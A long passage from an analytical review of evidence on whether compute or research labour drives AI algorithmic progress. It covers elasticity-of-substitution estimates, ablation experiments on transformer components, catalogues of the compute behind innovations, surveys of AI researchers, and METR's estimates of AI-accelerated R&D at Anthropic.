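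A third criticism was that the compute figures are far too low. Whitfill and Wu's method implies that OpenAI's research compute in 2023 and 2024 cost about $30 million, but the company reportedly spent at least $1 billion in 2024 alone. Whitfill and Wu replied that the size of the error doesn't matter as long as it is unrelated to relative prices. This is correct, but an error of more than 30-fold makes it hard to trust that the missing compute grew in step with the rest. They accepted that the error should make readers less certain of the results.

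### The dispute over compute as a bottleneck

The argument for a bottleneck is that researchers have to test their ideas, and the supply of chips limits the number of tests. In a CES model with σ below 1, equal starting weights and fixed compute, unlimited labour can multiply research effort by at most

$$2^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

The maximum is about 5-fold if σ is 0.7, which Oberfield and Raval (2014) estimated for American manufacturing, and about 30-fold if σ is 0.83. But factories are a poor guide to AI research, and their ratio of machines to workers has changed much less than AI companies' ratio of compute to staff might change.

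The history of AI is evidence against an elasticity of substitution (σ) as low as 0.7, at least for raw compute. By one rough estimate, the compute available for AI experiments grew about 100 million-fold in the 13 years after AlexNet, while research labour grew 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. If compute and labour had equal weights in 2012, σ was 0.7 and labour grew 1,000-fold, compute's share of an efficient research budget would have fallen to 0.7%. But at OpenAI, compute made up 59% of combined spending on salaries and research compute in 2024.

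If we instead work backwards from the 59% with the same σ, an efficient laboratory in 2012 would have spent more than 99% of its budget on compute, and hiring more researchers would have achieved almost nothing. That is also hard to believe. We can avoid both conclusions by assuming that compute and labour are closer to substitutes, or that σ has changed over time.

People who believe in a bottleneck can reply that the relevant input is the number of near-frontier experiments. This number has changed much less than raw compute, because training runs have grown along with research budgets. Companies have to buy more compute just to keep the number of experiments constant, which would explain why compute still takes a large share of spending. Whitfill and Wu's second version uses the same idea.

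If the number of near-frontier experiments has stayed constant and staff can't replace them, research effort has hardly grown in a decade. Yet algorithmic efficiency has kept growing at a roughly steady rate, which would require θ to be about 1, well above its value in other industries. Researchers may have become better at learning from small experiments, but that would mean the number of useful experiments has grown after all.

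If a company had OpenAI's chips, but its employees thought ten times more slowly and its best researcher was only as good as OpenAI's median one, it would surely make progress much more slowly than OpenAI. It would be a strange coincidence if slower and worse researchers held back progress that much but faster and better ones could hardly speed it up.

The counterargument is that the slow employees in the thought experiment would have more compute than they could use, whereas real researchers keep asking for more. So real companies may be near the point where compute starts to limit them. But even slow employees could use spare compute, for example by running every test at full size or letting a program search through many designs. I find the thought experiment convincing as evidence against a ceiling of two or three times today's speed, but it provides little evidence about a ceiling of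 thirty times.

### Research effort as a weighted average

Forecasters can measure past research effort without knowing σ. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes both Whitfill and Wu, define its growth as an average of the growth rates of the inputs, weighted by their shares of spending:

$$g_R = s_L\,g_L + s_E\,g_E + s_K\,g_K$$

Here *L* is human researchers, *E* is experimental compute and *K* is the compute used to run AI systems as research assistants. Each *s* is a share of research spending and each *g* is a growth rate. The weights, like the earlier estimates from budgets, are based on the assumption that companies minimize their costs.

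The formula holds whether the inputs are substitutes or complements, but only for small changes. When the inputs grow at different rates, the shares change in a way that depends on σ. The average can therefore describe past effort, given each year's shares, but it can't show what would happen if AI suddenly multiplied the labour.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research, *r*, using a tripling each year in algorithmic efficiency, staff and, roughly, experimental compute. Research effort then triples too, so *r* is 1. The shares of compute and staff don't affect this calculation because both inputs grow at the same rate.

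Spending shares matter a lot when compute and staff grow at different rates. The earlier estimate of *r* for OpenAI, 1.07, assumed that compute made up 67% of spending. With Douglas and Verstyuk's figure of 20%, the same growth rates give an *r* of about 1.7.

The calculation leaves out AI assistants because their share of spending is unknown and, until recently, was probably small. Leaving them out may soon make the estimate inaccurate. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI, which said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If that pace lasted a year, including an input that made up just 5% of spending would lower the estimated *r* from 1 to about 0.7.

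Another way to measure research effort is to adjust total spending for price changes. Suppose a company doubles its spending in a year and divides it equally between staff and compute. If wages rise by 5% and the price of compute falls by 30%, its research effort rises about 2.3-fold. Cunningham and colleagues note that nobody has published suitable price indexes for AI research or a series of companies' total research spending.

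Some figures exist for single years. Cunningham and colleagues report that Denain and Wu (2026) used public filings to estimate several companies' spending on research compute in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They found that Chinese companies divided this spending much as OpenAI did in 2024, when an estimated 90% went to experiments and 10% to final training. Morrison and colleagues (2026) found similar proportions for OLMo 3, a family of open language models.

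These results suggest that the press report behind the one-third rule used a different definition of research compute, or that the rule is badly wrong. They also make it more plausible that the proportions are similar across companies. But estimating σ requires knowing how the proportions changed over time, which single-year figures can't show. The figures also leave out salaries, so they don't give compute's share of total research spending.

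Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence on σ inconclusive and say it is still unclear whether researchers need more experimental compute as training runs grow. Different assumptions on this point produce the two estimates of σ, 2.58 and −0.10.

### What forecasters do with these numbers

The two estimates are so far apart that a forecaster can't simply choose one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites them as evidence of how wide the range is. He takes a central value of 0.61 for σ from an existing economic model of automation and varies σ from 0 to 0.83. He then simulates whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed amount of compute and a fixed number of human researchers. It does in 49% of his simulations, although he warns against reading that figure as a probability.

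Uncertainty about σ explains only 2% of the variation in the outcome. In the model, AI systems must become more efficient at tasks they can already do and also learn new ones, each fast enough for its score to exceed 1. Only the score for new tasks depends on σ. That score is 3.45 at Tadepalli's central values and would still be about 1.35 if σ were zero. The efficiency score is only 1.07, so the outcome usually depends on efficiency.

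Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs the AI researchers, and he states that his model does not cover shortages of compute for experiments or training. He also assumes that σ is below 1. His 2% therefore doesn't show whether compute for experiments is important.

Forecasts of a slowdown in compute depend less on σ for a different reason. When Whitfill and colleagues halved the growth of compute, including staff reduced the loss of growth in the time horizon only from 50% to about 45%. In their model, growth in the horizon is proportional to

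$$g_T + r\left[\tfrac{1}{3}\,g_E + \tfrac{2}{3}\,g_L\right]$$

where $g_T$ is the growth of training compute and *r* is about 0.95. Suppose training and experimental compute both grow 4-fold a year and staff 1.6-fold. The compute terms then supply 86% of the growth, so halving their growth rates removes 43%, close to the published figure.

Their formula assumes that σ is 1. The table uses the same numbers under other assumptions. Research effort eventually grows as fast as the faster-growing input if compute and labour are strong substitutes, and as fast as the slower-growing input if they are strong complements.

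| Assumption about research | Fall in the horizon's growth rate |
|---|---|
| Compute is the only input | 50% |
| σ is 1, staff grow 1.6-fold a year | 43% |
| σ is 1, staff grow 2.5-fold a year | 38% |
| Strong substitutes, in the long run | 50% |
| Strong complements, in the long run | 38% |

A compute slowdown hinders progress less when raw compute and staff are complements, because staff were already the scarcer input. The effect varies by only 12 percentage points across all cases, because training compute raises the horizon directly in each one.

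The forecast dates depend more on other choices. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections, in which compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and then slows. At 80% reliability instead of 50%, the one-month horizon arrives seven years later than on the old trend. They also find weak evidence that each further increase in training compute raises the horizon by less than the one before. If this happens as well, the delay to a one-week horizon at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven.

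The starting trend is uncertain as well. In their model, the horizon doubles about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Tadepalli cites updated METR figures in which it has doubled every 131 days since 2023. If the pace really changed, we can't treat the past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth as fixed.

Including staff may not soften a slowdown. The 45% figure assumes that companies keep hiring at the old rate while their compute grows more slowly. Whitfill and colleagues point out that the same investment pays for both, so a shortage of money would probably slow hiring too. If both growth rates halved, the horizon's growth would again fall by the full 50%. The 45% loss is more likely if compute slows because chips or electricity are scarce, since companies would still have money to hire more people.

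## Experiments that vary compute or algorithms directly

An experiment avoids reverse causation because the researcher sets the input. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that existing data on AI research are so unreliable that experiments are now the best way to get better evidence.

Nearly all the results so far come from training experiments, which change a model's design or compute and measure how well the model performs. These experiments can show how much a known method gains from compute, but not how quickly people find new methods. A trial could study that by changing research teams' staff or compute and measuring how much they discover.

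Training experiments are still a useful check on studies that infer algorithmic progress from published models. Those studies usually assume that all models released on the same date have equally good algorithms. Anson Ho, who led two of them, calls this assumption clearly false in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). He cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that progress could be as much as nine times slower than one of Ho's estimates.

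### Removing innovations one at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold saving in compute that Ho's 2024 study implied for language models. They started with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards, replaced one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

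| Newer choice | Older choice | Saving in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW, a method of adjusting the parameters | SGD, a simpler method | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU, a function inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17-fold |
| Newer schedules for the size of each adjustment | Older schedules | under 1.05-fold |

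Multiplying such savings exaggerates their combined effect. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four transformer components to older versions at once, they expected the model to need 3.55 times as much compute, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than in a Model T. The 1.33 figure is uncertain because it comes from curves fitted to many models, and comparing individual training runs gives 2.7.

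They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the design most language researchers used before the transformer appeared in 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each piece of text) brings the total to about 76-fold. That leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

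### How the transformer's advantage grows

Gundlach and colleagues then asked whether the savings are larger in larger models. They trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, the largest with 29 million parameters, and fitted the same kind of curve to each design:

$$L - 1.9 = k\,C^{-a}$$

Here *L* is the loss, *C* is training compute and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model can avoid. The exponent *a* is 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers, so ten times the compute cuts the avoidable loss by 14% in an LSTM and 19% in a transformer.

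This small difference makes the transformer's advantage grow with compute. To match a transformer trained with compute *C*, an LSTM needs more compute by a factor proportional to *C* to the power 0.39 (0.093/0.067 − 1), which grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in *C*. The reported advantage is 7.9-fold at one level of loss and 29-fold at a lower one. But transformers with and without the later improvements had nearly the same exponent, 0.093 and 0.089, so those improvements save roughly the same proportion of compute at every size.

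A second change that depends on scale is the Hoffmann team's correction to the balance between model size and training text. It replaced a 2020 rule by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, who had recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute the older rule wasted by assuming that the Hoffmann team's published equation was correct; they did not test this experimentally. Their formula gives a saving of about 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and 18-fold at 10²⁴. Nobody knows which rule the developers of many models followed.

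The table shows how they account for the total at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023.

| Change | Saving | Share of the total, in logarithms | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold | 72% | Extrapolated from small models |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% | Calculated from a published equation |
| Later components and mixture of experts | 2.6-fold | 12% | Small experiments and published estimates |
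| All changes | 3,360-fold | 100% | |

The shares are calculated from logarithms because the savings multiply. The first two changes make up 88% of the total. The remaining gap to Ho's estimate is a factor of 6.5. An earlier version of the paper put the share at 91%, according to *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, but that version extrapolated to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, the frontier in 2025.

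The 88% relies on less independent evidence than the table suggests. Gundlach and colleagues never trained a transformer sized by Kaplan's rule. They compared LSTMs with well-proportioned transformers, extrapolated to a saving of about 1,300-fold, and used the calculation to split that saving between the two changes. An error in the calculation would alter the split but not the 88%, whereas an error in the LSTM comparison would alter both.

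That comparison extrapolates across nearly five orders of magnitude of compute, because their largest model used only about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, by the usual approximation of six FLOP per parameter per training token. If the curves' values at 10¹⁶ FLOP are held fixed, narrowing the gap between the two exponents by 25% cuts the total saving from 3,360-fold to 485-fold, and widening it by 25% raises the saving to 35,860-fold. The two changes still account for most of the total in both cases.

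The exponents could be wrong if the researchers found better settings for one design than for the other. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design and confirmed that two-layer LSTMs did worse than one-layer LSTMs. But they found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, whereas the field spent years learning how to scale transformers. Better settings for large LSTMs would shrink the 352-fold saving. I find it convincing that the transformer's advantage grows with compute within the tested range, but I would not rely on the size of the saving at 2023 levels of compute.

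### When ideas need more compute to pay off

Studies of algorithmic progress usually attribute reductions in the compute needed to reach a given performance to new ideas. But if an idea saves more compute at larger scales, measured progress can continue even without new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if researchers had invented nothing after the modern mixture-of-experts transformer, but training compute had kept growing 4.1-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency measured against an LSTM would still appear to grow by 63% a year.

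The same series of models would show no progress when measured against an ordinary transformer, because the advantage of mixture of experts is treated as a constant factor of two. Both figures are correct, but they measure progress against different baselines. A forecaster who sees rapid progress relative to an LSTM therefore can't assume that methods are still improving relative to current ones.

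In the earlier example, training compute grew 4-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grew 2.7-fold. Algorithms therefore accounted for 42% of total growth, and research labour could have contributed at most that share through better algorithms. If growing scale supplied a factor of 1.63 of the 2.7, only 1.66-fold a year would remain for new methods, and labour's maximum share would fall to about 21%.

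Compute and the transformer share credit for the other half, because each made the other more valuable. Additional compute would have achieved much less if it had gone into LSTMs, and the transformer would have saved much less without the additional compute. The finding therefore implies a higher marginal contribution from compute, and also from good ideas while compute is growing.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses the paper's earlier figures to show how much fixed compute would have slowed progress. The total compute saving was 21,400-fold along the historical path of growing compute, but 155-fold with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. At that fixed scale, the compute needed to reach a given loss would have halved about every 13 months instead of every 7. Most of the 155-fold saving came from the transformer, so progress at that scale has been even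 slower since the transformer was introduced.

Forethought also suggests that Gundlach's team may have understated the effect of scale. Two other studies estimate how much mixture of experts reduces the compute needed. One estimates a 7-fold reduction at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold reduction at 10²⁰ FLOP, and in both the reduction grows with compute. Other methods become less useful as compute grows. One study found that filtering training data helps at small scale, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

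Anson Ho finds the case for scale dependence fairly strong but objects to extrapolating so far and to the limited treatment of data. In his Epoch AI essay, he notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data could explain this more easily than transformers becoming more efficient at scale. Gundlach's team ran no experiments on data and did not cover the later stages of training, where developers have recently made large gains. Ho would like to see similar experiments with much more compute.

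Cunningham and colleagues accept that the usual model, in which capability depends on algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, is wrong. They give an extreme alternative:

$$\text{capability} = \min(A, T)\times T$$

Here *A* is the quality of algorithms and *T* is training compute. Better algorithms help only until *A* reaches *T*, so with fixed compute, capability cannot exceed *T*². If AI research worked like this, hiring more researchers during a compute shortage would eventually stop improving capability.

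They also explain why this danger may be smaller than it looks from history. Researchers may have developed methods that suit large models because they expected compute to keep growing. If it stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as some university laboratories already do. Training experiments can't settle this because they test only methods that already exist.

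Scale also affects whether researchers recognise a good idea. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* (2025) cites multi-query attention, a change that reduces the memory a transformer needs. Its inventor tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, and its benefits became clear only as models grew. Forethought argues that larger experiments require less judgement from researchers, since even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale. If so, compute can replace some research skill, at least in choosing between known options.

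### The compute behind published innovations

Researchers may be able to discover a method with little compute even if the method needs a lot of compute to be useful. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated how much compute researchers used to develop 36 pre-training innovations. Barnett chose innovations that the developers of two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had used. For each one, he used the original paper to estimate the compute for every model the team had trained, including comparison runs, and added up the results.

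The original transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, on a single machine with eight graphics chips. The innovation in the catalogue that used the most compute, a method of training models to predict several pieces of text at once, took nearly 10,000 times as much. Yet Gundlach's team attribute most of the progress to the transformer. Its later benefits, however, depended on a great deal of compute.

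Nine of the 36 innovations required almost no computation. Most of these are ways to split a training run across many chips, and their inventors needed a large cluster for a short time to test them. Barnett therefore also recorded hardware capacity, the number of operations per second that each team's chips could perform.

Studies that compare published models count the gains from this sort of engineering as gains from compute. But *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that engineers have to work hard to keep chips as busy in larger clusters as in smaller ones.

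Among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of calculation, the compute used grew about 2.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 3.4. Hardware capacity grew 2.1-fold a year. Both grew faster than computing per dollar, which rose about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were spending more as well as benefiting from cheaper chips. Researchers with larger budgets may run more experiments, so the growth in compute doesn't show that later innovations required more of it.

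The trend is also relevant to the dispute over near-frontier experiments. If experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest models, the compute behind each innovation would probably have grown 4- to 5-fold a year, as training compute did. It grew more slowly, which suggests that researchers could learn from experiments that were shrinking relative to the largest models. This evidence is weak because the catalogue mixes universities with companies and counts each paper's total compute, not the size of its largest experiment.

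Barnett found that about half the innovations in the catalogue would still have been possible if no team could use more compute than was used to train GPT-2, or more than eight Nvidia H100 chips. He concluded that such limits alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

His table suggests a less reassuring conclusion for recent work. The counts below use a limit of 10²¹ FLOP per innovation, which also allows half of the innovations in the catalogue.

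| Date of innovation | Number in the catalogue | Possible under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2023 | 22 | 15 (68%) |
| 2023 and 2024 | 14 | 3 (21%) |

A compute limit that would have blocked few early innovations would therefore have blocked most of the later ones, unless their inventors could have succeeded with less compute. Barnett recognises that limits could become more restrictive, and projects that the median innovation would use about 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028 if the trend continued.

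The count gives every innovation equal weight, so half the innovations may account for more or less than half the progress. It also leaves out failed projects, earlier research and later tests at larger scale, so the figures are lower bounds on the compute that researchers used. They are not lower bounds on the compute that researchers needed, because a team with limited compute would run smaller experiments and abandon weak ideas sooner.

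Barnett's study is an observational catalogue rather than an experiment that limited compute and measured what researchers achieved. It also doesn't measure labour, so it can't show whether a team with less compute could have made up for it with more people.

### Natural experiments on access to compute

In 2022, the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China. The restrictions look like a natural experiment because the American government, not the affected laboratories, decided to cut the supply. Barnett infers that they are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, which probably have enough hardware already. He bases this on his catalogue of the compute behind past innovations, most of them from American institutions, and didn't measure research in China before and after the restrictions.

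A direct estimate of the effect of restricting chip exports to China would compare the change in Chinese laboratories' output with the change elsewhere. But companies may have stockpiled chips or rented them abroad, so they may have lost less compute than the restrictions imply. The restrictions may also have pushed Chinese researchers towards more efficient methods. In that case the comparison would measure the overall effect of the policy, but not how much the same research programme would gain from more compute.

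Grants of computing time could provide a cleaner test. When a committee scores applications and funds those above a fixed mark, the teams just above and just below it should be nearly equal in quality. Any later difference in their results would mostly reflect the grant, provided the unsuccessful teams didn't obtain similar compute elsewhere. This would measure the value of compute at the scale of a university grant, and the value to a leading company may be very different.

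No such study appears in the review by Cunningham and colleagues.

### Randomising labour and compute

Cunningham and colleagues propose a trial in which AI companies randomise labour and compute. A simple version would have four groups: one with normal resources, one with more staff, one with more compute and one with more of both. Comparing the second and third groups with the first would give the marginal contributions of labour and compute. The fourth would show whether having more of one input makes the other more valuable.

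The effect of increasing compute alone depends on the size of the increase. The table shows how much output would rise, assuming that both inputs start with equal weight and that doubling both doubles output.

| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Output with twice the compute | Output with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 1.41 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 | 1.46 times | 4.3 times |

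Doubling compute produces such a small difference between strong complements and strong substitutes that ordinary variation between teams would easily hide it. A tenfold increase would make the two much easier to tell apart.

The experiment would be cheaper with AI agents in place of human researchers. A company can run ten copies of an agent as easily as one, give each group a different computing budget and repeat the trial many times. The agents would also start with identical ability, which would remove the differences in skill that make human teams hard to compare. But the results would apply to human researchers only if people and agents respond to extra compute in similar ways.

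A survey of managers would be the cheapest option. But to identify σ in the example above, managers would have to know whether doubling compute raises output by 33% or 46%, which seems too much to expect. They could still give useful answers about which input they would rather double.

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues listed surveys and field experiments inside leading AI companies as future work, and cited no completed trial that randomised both inputs. The closest result they describe comes from METR, which measured how much AI agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, at different levels of spending. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. METR estimated from interviews with human contributors that each 1% increase in speed took about $2,500 of human labour.

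The curve for the agents came from a single run. Their costs combined the compute used to run them with the compute used for their experiments, so the test can't separate labour from experimental compute. It does suggest a problem for trials that use AI labour, because if agents run out of ideas sooner than people do, adding more of them will make research labour look less valuable than it is.

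## What researchers report and which papers succeed

Without a trial that changes a team's staff or compute, the simplest approach is to ask researchers what limits their work. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, put this question to AI researchers in the United States in a survey in the summer of 2022. Musser, Gelles and colleagues (2023) published the first report as *The Main Resource is the Human*. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) described the methods and statistical tests in *Resource Democratization*.

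CSET drew up a list of 27,172 authors from 20 leading AI journals and conferences, plus 3,894 people in technical AI jobs. Its survey received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. Gelles and colleagues don't state a response rate, but it would be below 2% if CSET invited everyone on the list. Of those who completed the survey, 67% worked in academia and 29% in industry.

| Question | People | Compute | Data |
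|---|---|---|---|
| Very or extremely important to your most significant recent project | 90% | 52% | 51% |
| First priority if your project's budget doubled | 52% | about 20% | about 20% |
| Strongly agree that it drove AI progress in the past decade | 32% | 59% | 47% |
| Strongly agree that it will drive AI progress in the next decade | 35% | 40% | 44% |

### Talent and compute in individual projects

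Researchers put talent first in their own projects, but the wording of the first question made this likely. It referred to "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" and, separately, to "large amounts of compute". Few people would say that their best work took no skill, but a researcher whose project depended on eight graphics chips may not call that a large amount of compute.

The budget question comes closer to measuring marginal contribution because it is about extra money. But most of that money can go to staff even when an extra dollar spent on compute would achieve just as much as one spent on staff. According to the pooled vision estimates, about two thirds of an efficient budget goes to staff. The 52% also combines two options, hiring researchers and hiring programmers or engineers.

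When CSET asked what the government could usefully provide, 325 people chose grant funding, the most popular answer, while 268 chose compute and 148 chose technical staff. Gelles and colleagues suggest that researchers like flexible resources, and that "technical staff" could mean outsiders the researchers had not vetted.

CSET also asked how often a shortage had made people reject, revise or abandon a project in the past two years. Respondents rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute. For revised projects, there was no significant difference between compute and researchers, and 76% of respondents had revised a project at least sometimes for lack of compute. This pattern makes sense if a team short of chips can train a smaller model, while a team short of people has to drop the project. Compute shortages would then mostly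 make projects less ambitious, and this effect would not be visible in a count of cancelled projects.

Researchers also choose projects that suit their resources. One respondent wanted more compute but was "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". Someone like this could truthfully report that compute never stops their work, even if they would do different research with a larger cluster. The 43% who had never rejected a project for lack of compute may include many such people.

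### Differences between employers and subfields

Academics reported spending significantly less on compute than industry researchers, but using a similar number of GPU-hours (one graphics chip running for one hour) on their most compute-intensive project. Many academics use university hardware at no extra cost, so their spending is a poor measure of how much compute they use. GPU-hours are also an imperfect measure, because an hour on an old chip counts the same as an hour on a much faster one. Academics were more likely to say that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it, but they were not significantly more worried that a shortage would limit their contributions over the next decade.

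Researchers' views on compute differed more clearly by how much they currently used than by employer. Heavy users worried more about future access, and the academics who used the most worried most. According to CSET, heavy users were also more likely to choose compute as their first budget priority. They may have chosen compute-intensive topics because they already believed in them, or they may have learned from experience how much additional compute would help.

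The survey provides less evidence about subfields. It included 151 people in computer vision, 143 in language processing, 80 in reinforcement learning and 72 in robotics, and respondents could choose more than one field. Gelles and colleagues list people who work on language models among the groups with distinctive needs or preferences, but consider these groups too small for strong conclusions.

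That is a serious limitation now, because the survey took place a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Musser later argued in an opinion article that policy should suit the whole field rather than "a few important but anomalous language models", but such models soon became much less unusual. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, found that papers on foundation models (large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots) rose from 2% of accepted papers at leading conferences in 2022 to 35% in 2024.

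However, researchers answering a new survey might not rank compute first. Only 13% of the foundation model papers were mainly about pre-training, and about half studied how finished models perform or run. Most projects used one to eight graphics chips. The average AI author may therefore still value colleagues more than computing power, even if the few hundred people who train the largest models value computing power more.

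### What researchers credit for the field's progress

The CSET respondents put talent first in their own work but gave compute the most credit for the field's progress over the past decade. Both answers can be right, because an input can account for much of past growth even if adding more of another input would help more. A small number of very large projects may also have driven much of the progress, and few respondents would have worked on them.

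Personal experience also seems to affect these judgements. People who used more compute were more likely to say that it had driven the field's progress and would continue to do so. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes that CSET itself warned about self-interest in researchers' predictions. CSET's respondents expected better algorithms to matter more in future, a belief that suits people who design algorithms.

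AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asked a more precise question about past progress. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers from autumn 2023. The 2,778 participants, about 15% of those contacted, had published at one of six leading venues in the previous year. Most questions went to only some of them, to keep the survey short.

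Grace and colleagues asked respondents to estimate how much less AI progress there would have been over the past decade with only half as much of one input: researcher effort, the fall in computing costs, work on training datasets, funding or progress in algorithms. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have reduced progress most, and that halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have reduced it least. Opinions on each input varied widely. The typical answers were fairly similar across inputs, so Grace and colleagues see the results as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant driver of progress.

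In principle, we can convert each answer into an elasticity. If halving an input reduces progress by a fraction *x*, and we ignore how past discoveries affect later ones, then

$$\text{elasticity} = -\log_2(1-x)$$

An answer of 20% implies an elasticity of 0.32, and 50% implies an elasticity of 1. An answer of 100% implies an infinite elasticity, which is hard to believe for researcher effort, since half the researchers would surely have discovered something. Grace and colleagues received more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected and suspect that some people misunderstood the question.

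The reductions are also not equivalent. For computing, respondents had to imagine costs falling half as far on a logarithmic scale, a wording chosen to match earlier surveys. If computing per dollar rises 1.3-fold a year, it rises about 14-fold in a decade. Half of that on a logarithmic scale is 3.7-fold, so at the end of the decade a dollar would buy only 27% as much computing as it actually did. Averaged over the decade on the same scale, the cut is close to a halving. But a respondent who thought costs had fallen 100-fold would have to imagine a tenfold cut by the end. The size of the imagined cut could therefore explain part of compute's lead over researchers.

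The inputs also overlap. Halving funding would leave less money for both researchers and chips, and progress in algorithms comes largely from research. Someone who thinks researchers matter because they invent algorithms could reasonably credit either researchers or algorithms. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about whether compute or labour contributes more at the margin.

AI Impacts conducted a newer survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, covers the survey's forecasts of AI timelines and risks but not the inputs to progress. About 10% of the 19,874 people invited replied, and 1,580 remained after screening. The survey's organisers think it probably underrepresents researchers at leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less. These researchers are the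 most likely to know what large amounts of compute can achieve.

An older survey, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019), asked experts how unlimited computing resources would affect the rate of AI progress, but had no comparable question about unlimited talent. It found that 51.2% expected the rate to at least double. This is weaker support for compute than it may seem, because someone who expects the rate only to double must believe that something else soon becomes the bottleneck. In a CES model with equal starting weights, a doubling limit implies an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

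Researchers can also value compute without believing that it is enough. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* (2025) describes a survey of 475 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought adding compute and data to current models was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. This result is about whether current methods can reach a particular goal, so it can't show whether more compute would speed up progress more than additional researchers would.

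### Self-reports about AI assistance in 2026

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students, and asked how much more value they created with AI tools. Their answers are relevant because AI assistance can work like an increase in research labour. Self-reports like these don't show how much a whole research programme speeds up, since that also depends on compute.

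In a METR note from July 2026, the author guesses that AI will double the overall speed of research and development at Anthropic when it makes researchers about 3.5 times as productive. Since 3.5 to the power 0.55 is about 2, this implies an elasticity of about 0.55 for research labour. This is one person's guess, but it is a direct estimate of how much additional labour achieves without additional compute.

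Later in 2026, METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. In informal polls, staff who used the company's best internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times.

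If labour became 12 times as productive and this alone doubled progress, the elasticity of labour would be 0.28. This nearly matches the pooled estimate for skill in computer vision, though probably by coincidence. If staff were only three times as productive, the same doubling would imply an elasticity of 0.63. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little effort and individual gains don't translate directly into a faster company. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) criticised a survey of Anthropic staff for its small sample and its framing, and noted that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

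METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI use, with a lot of uncertainty. This supports the idea that more research labour can speed up progress without faster growth in training compute, although experimental compute may still have played a part. METR also saw no shortage of compute, data or algorithms that would stop progress over the following year, but had little confidence in this. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports, Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

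Interviews can also reveal work that is never published. The Decoder reports that the human contributors METR interviewed about the NanoGPT training task had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. A study of published papers misses most of the labour behind the successful ideas.

### Computing resources and published papers

Hao and colleagues studied publication outcomes directly. They selected 5,889 papers on foundation models from the 34,828 papers accepted at eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. They added 628 rejected or withdrawn submissions to one conference, ICLR, and used a language model to search all 6,517 papers for details of hardware, data and funding.

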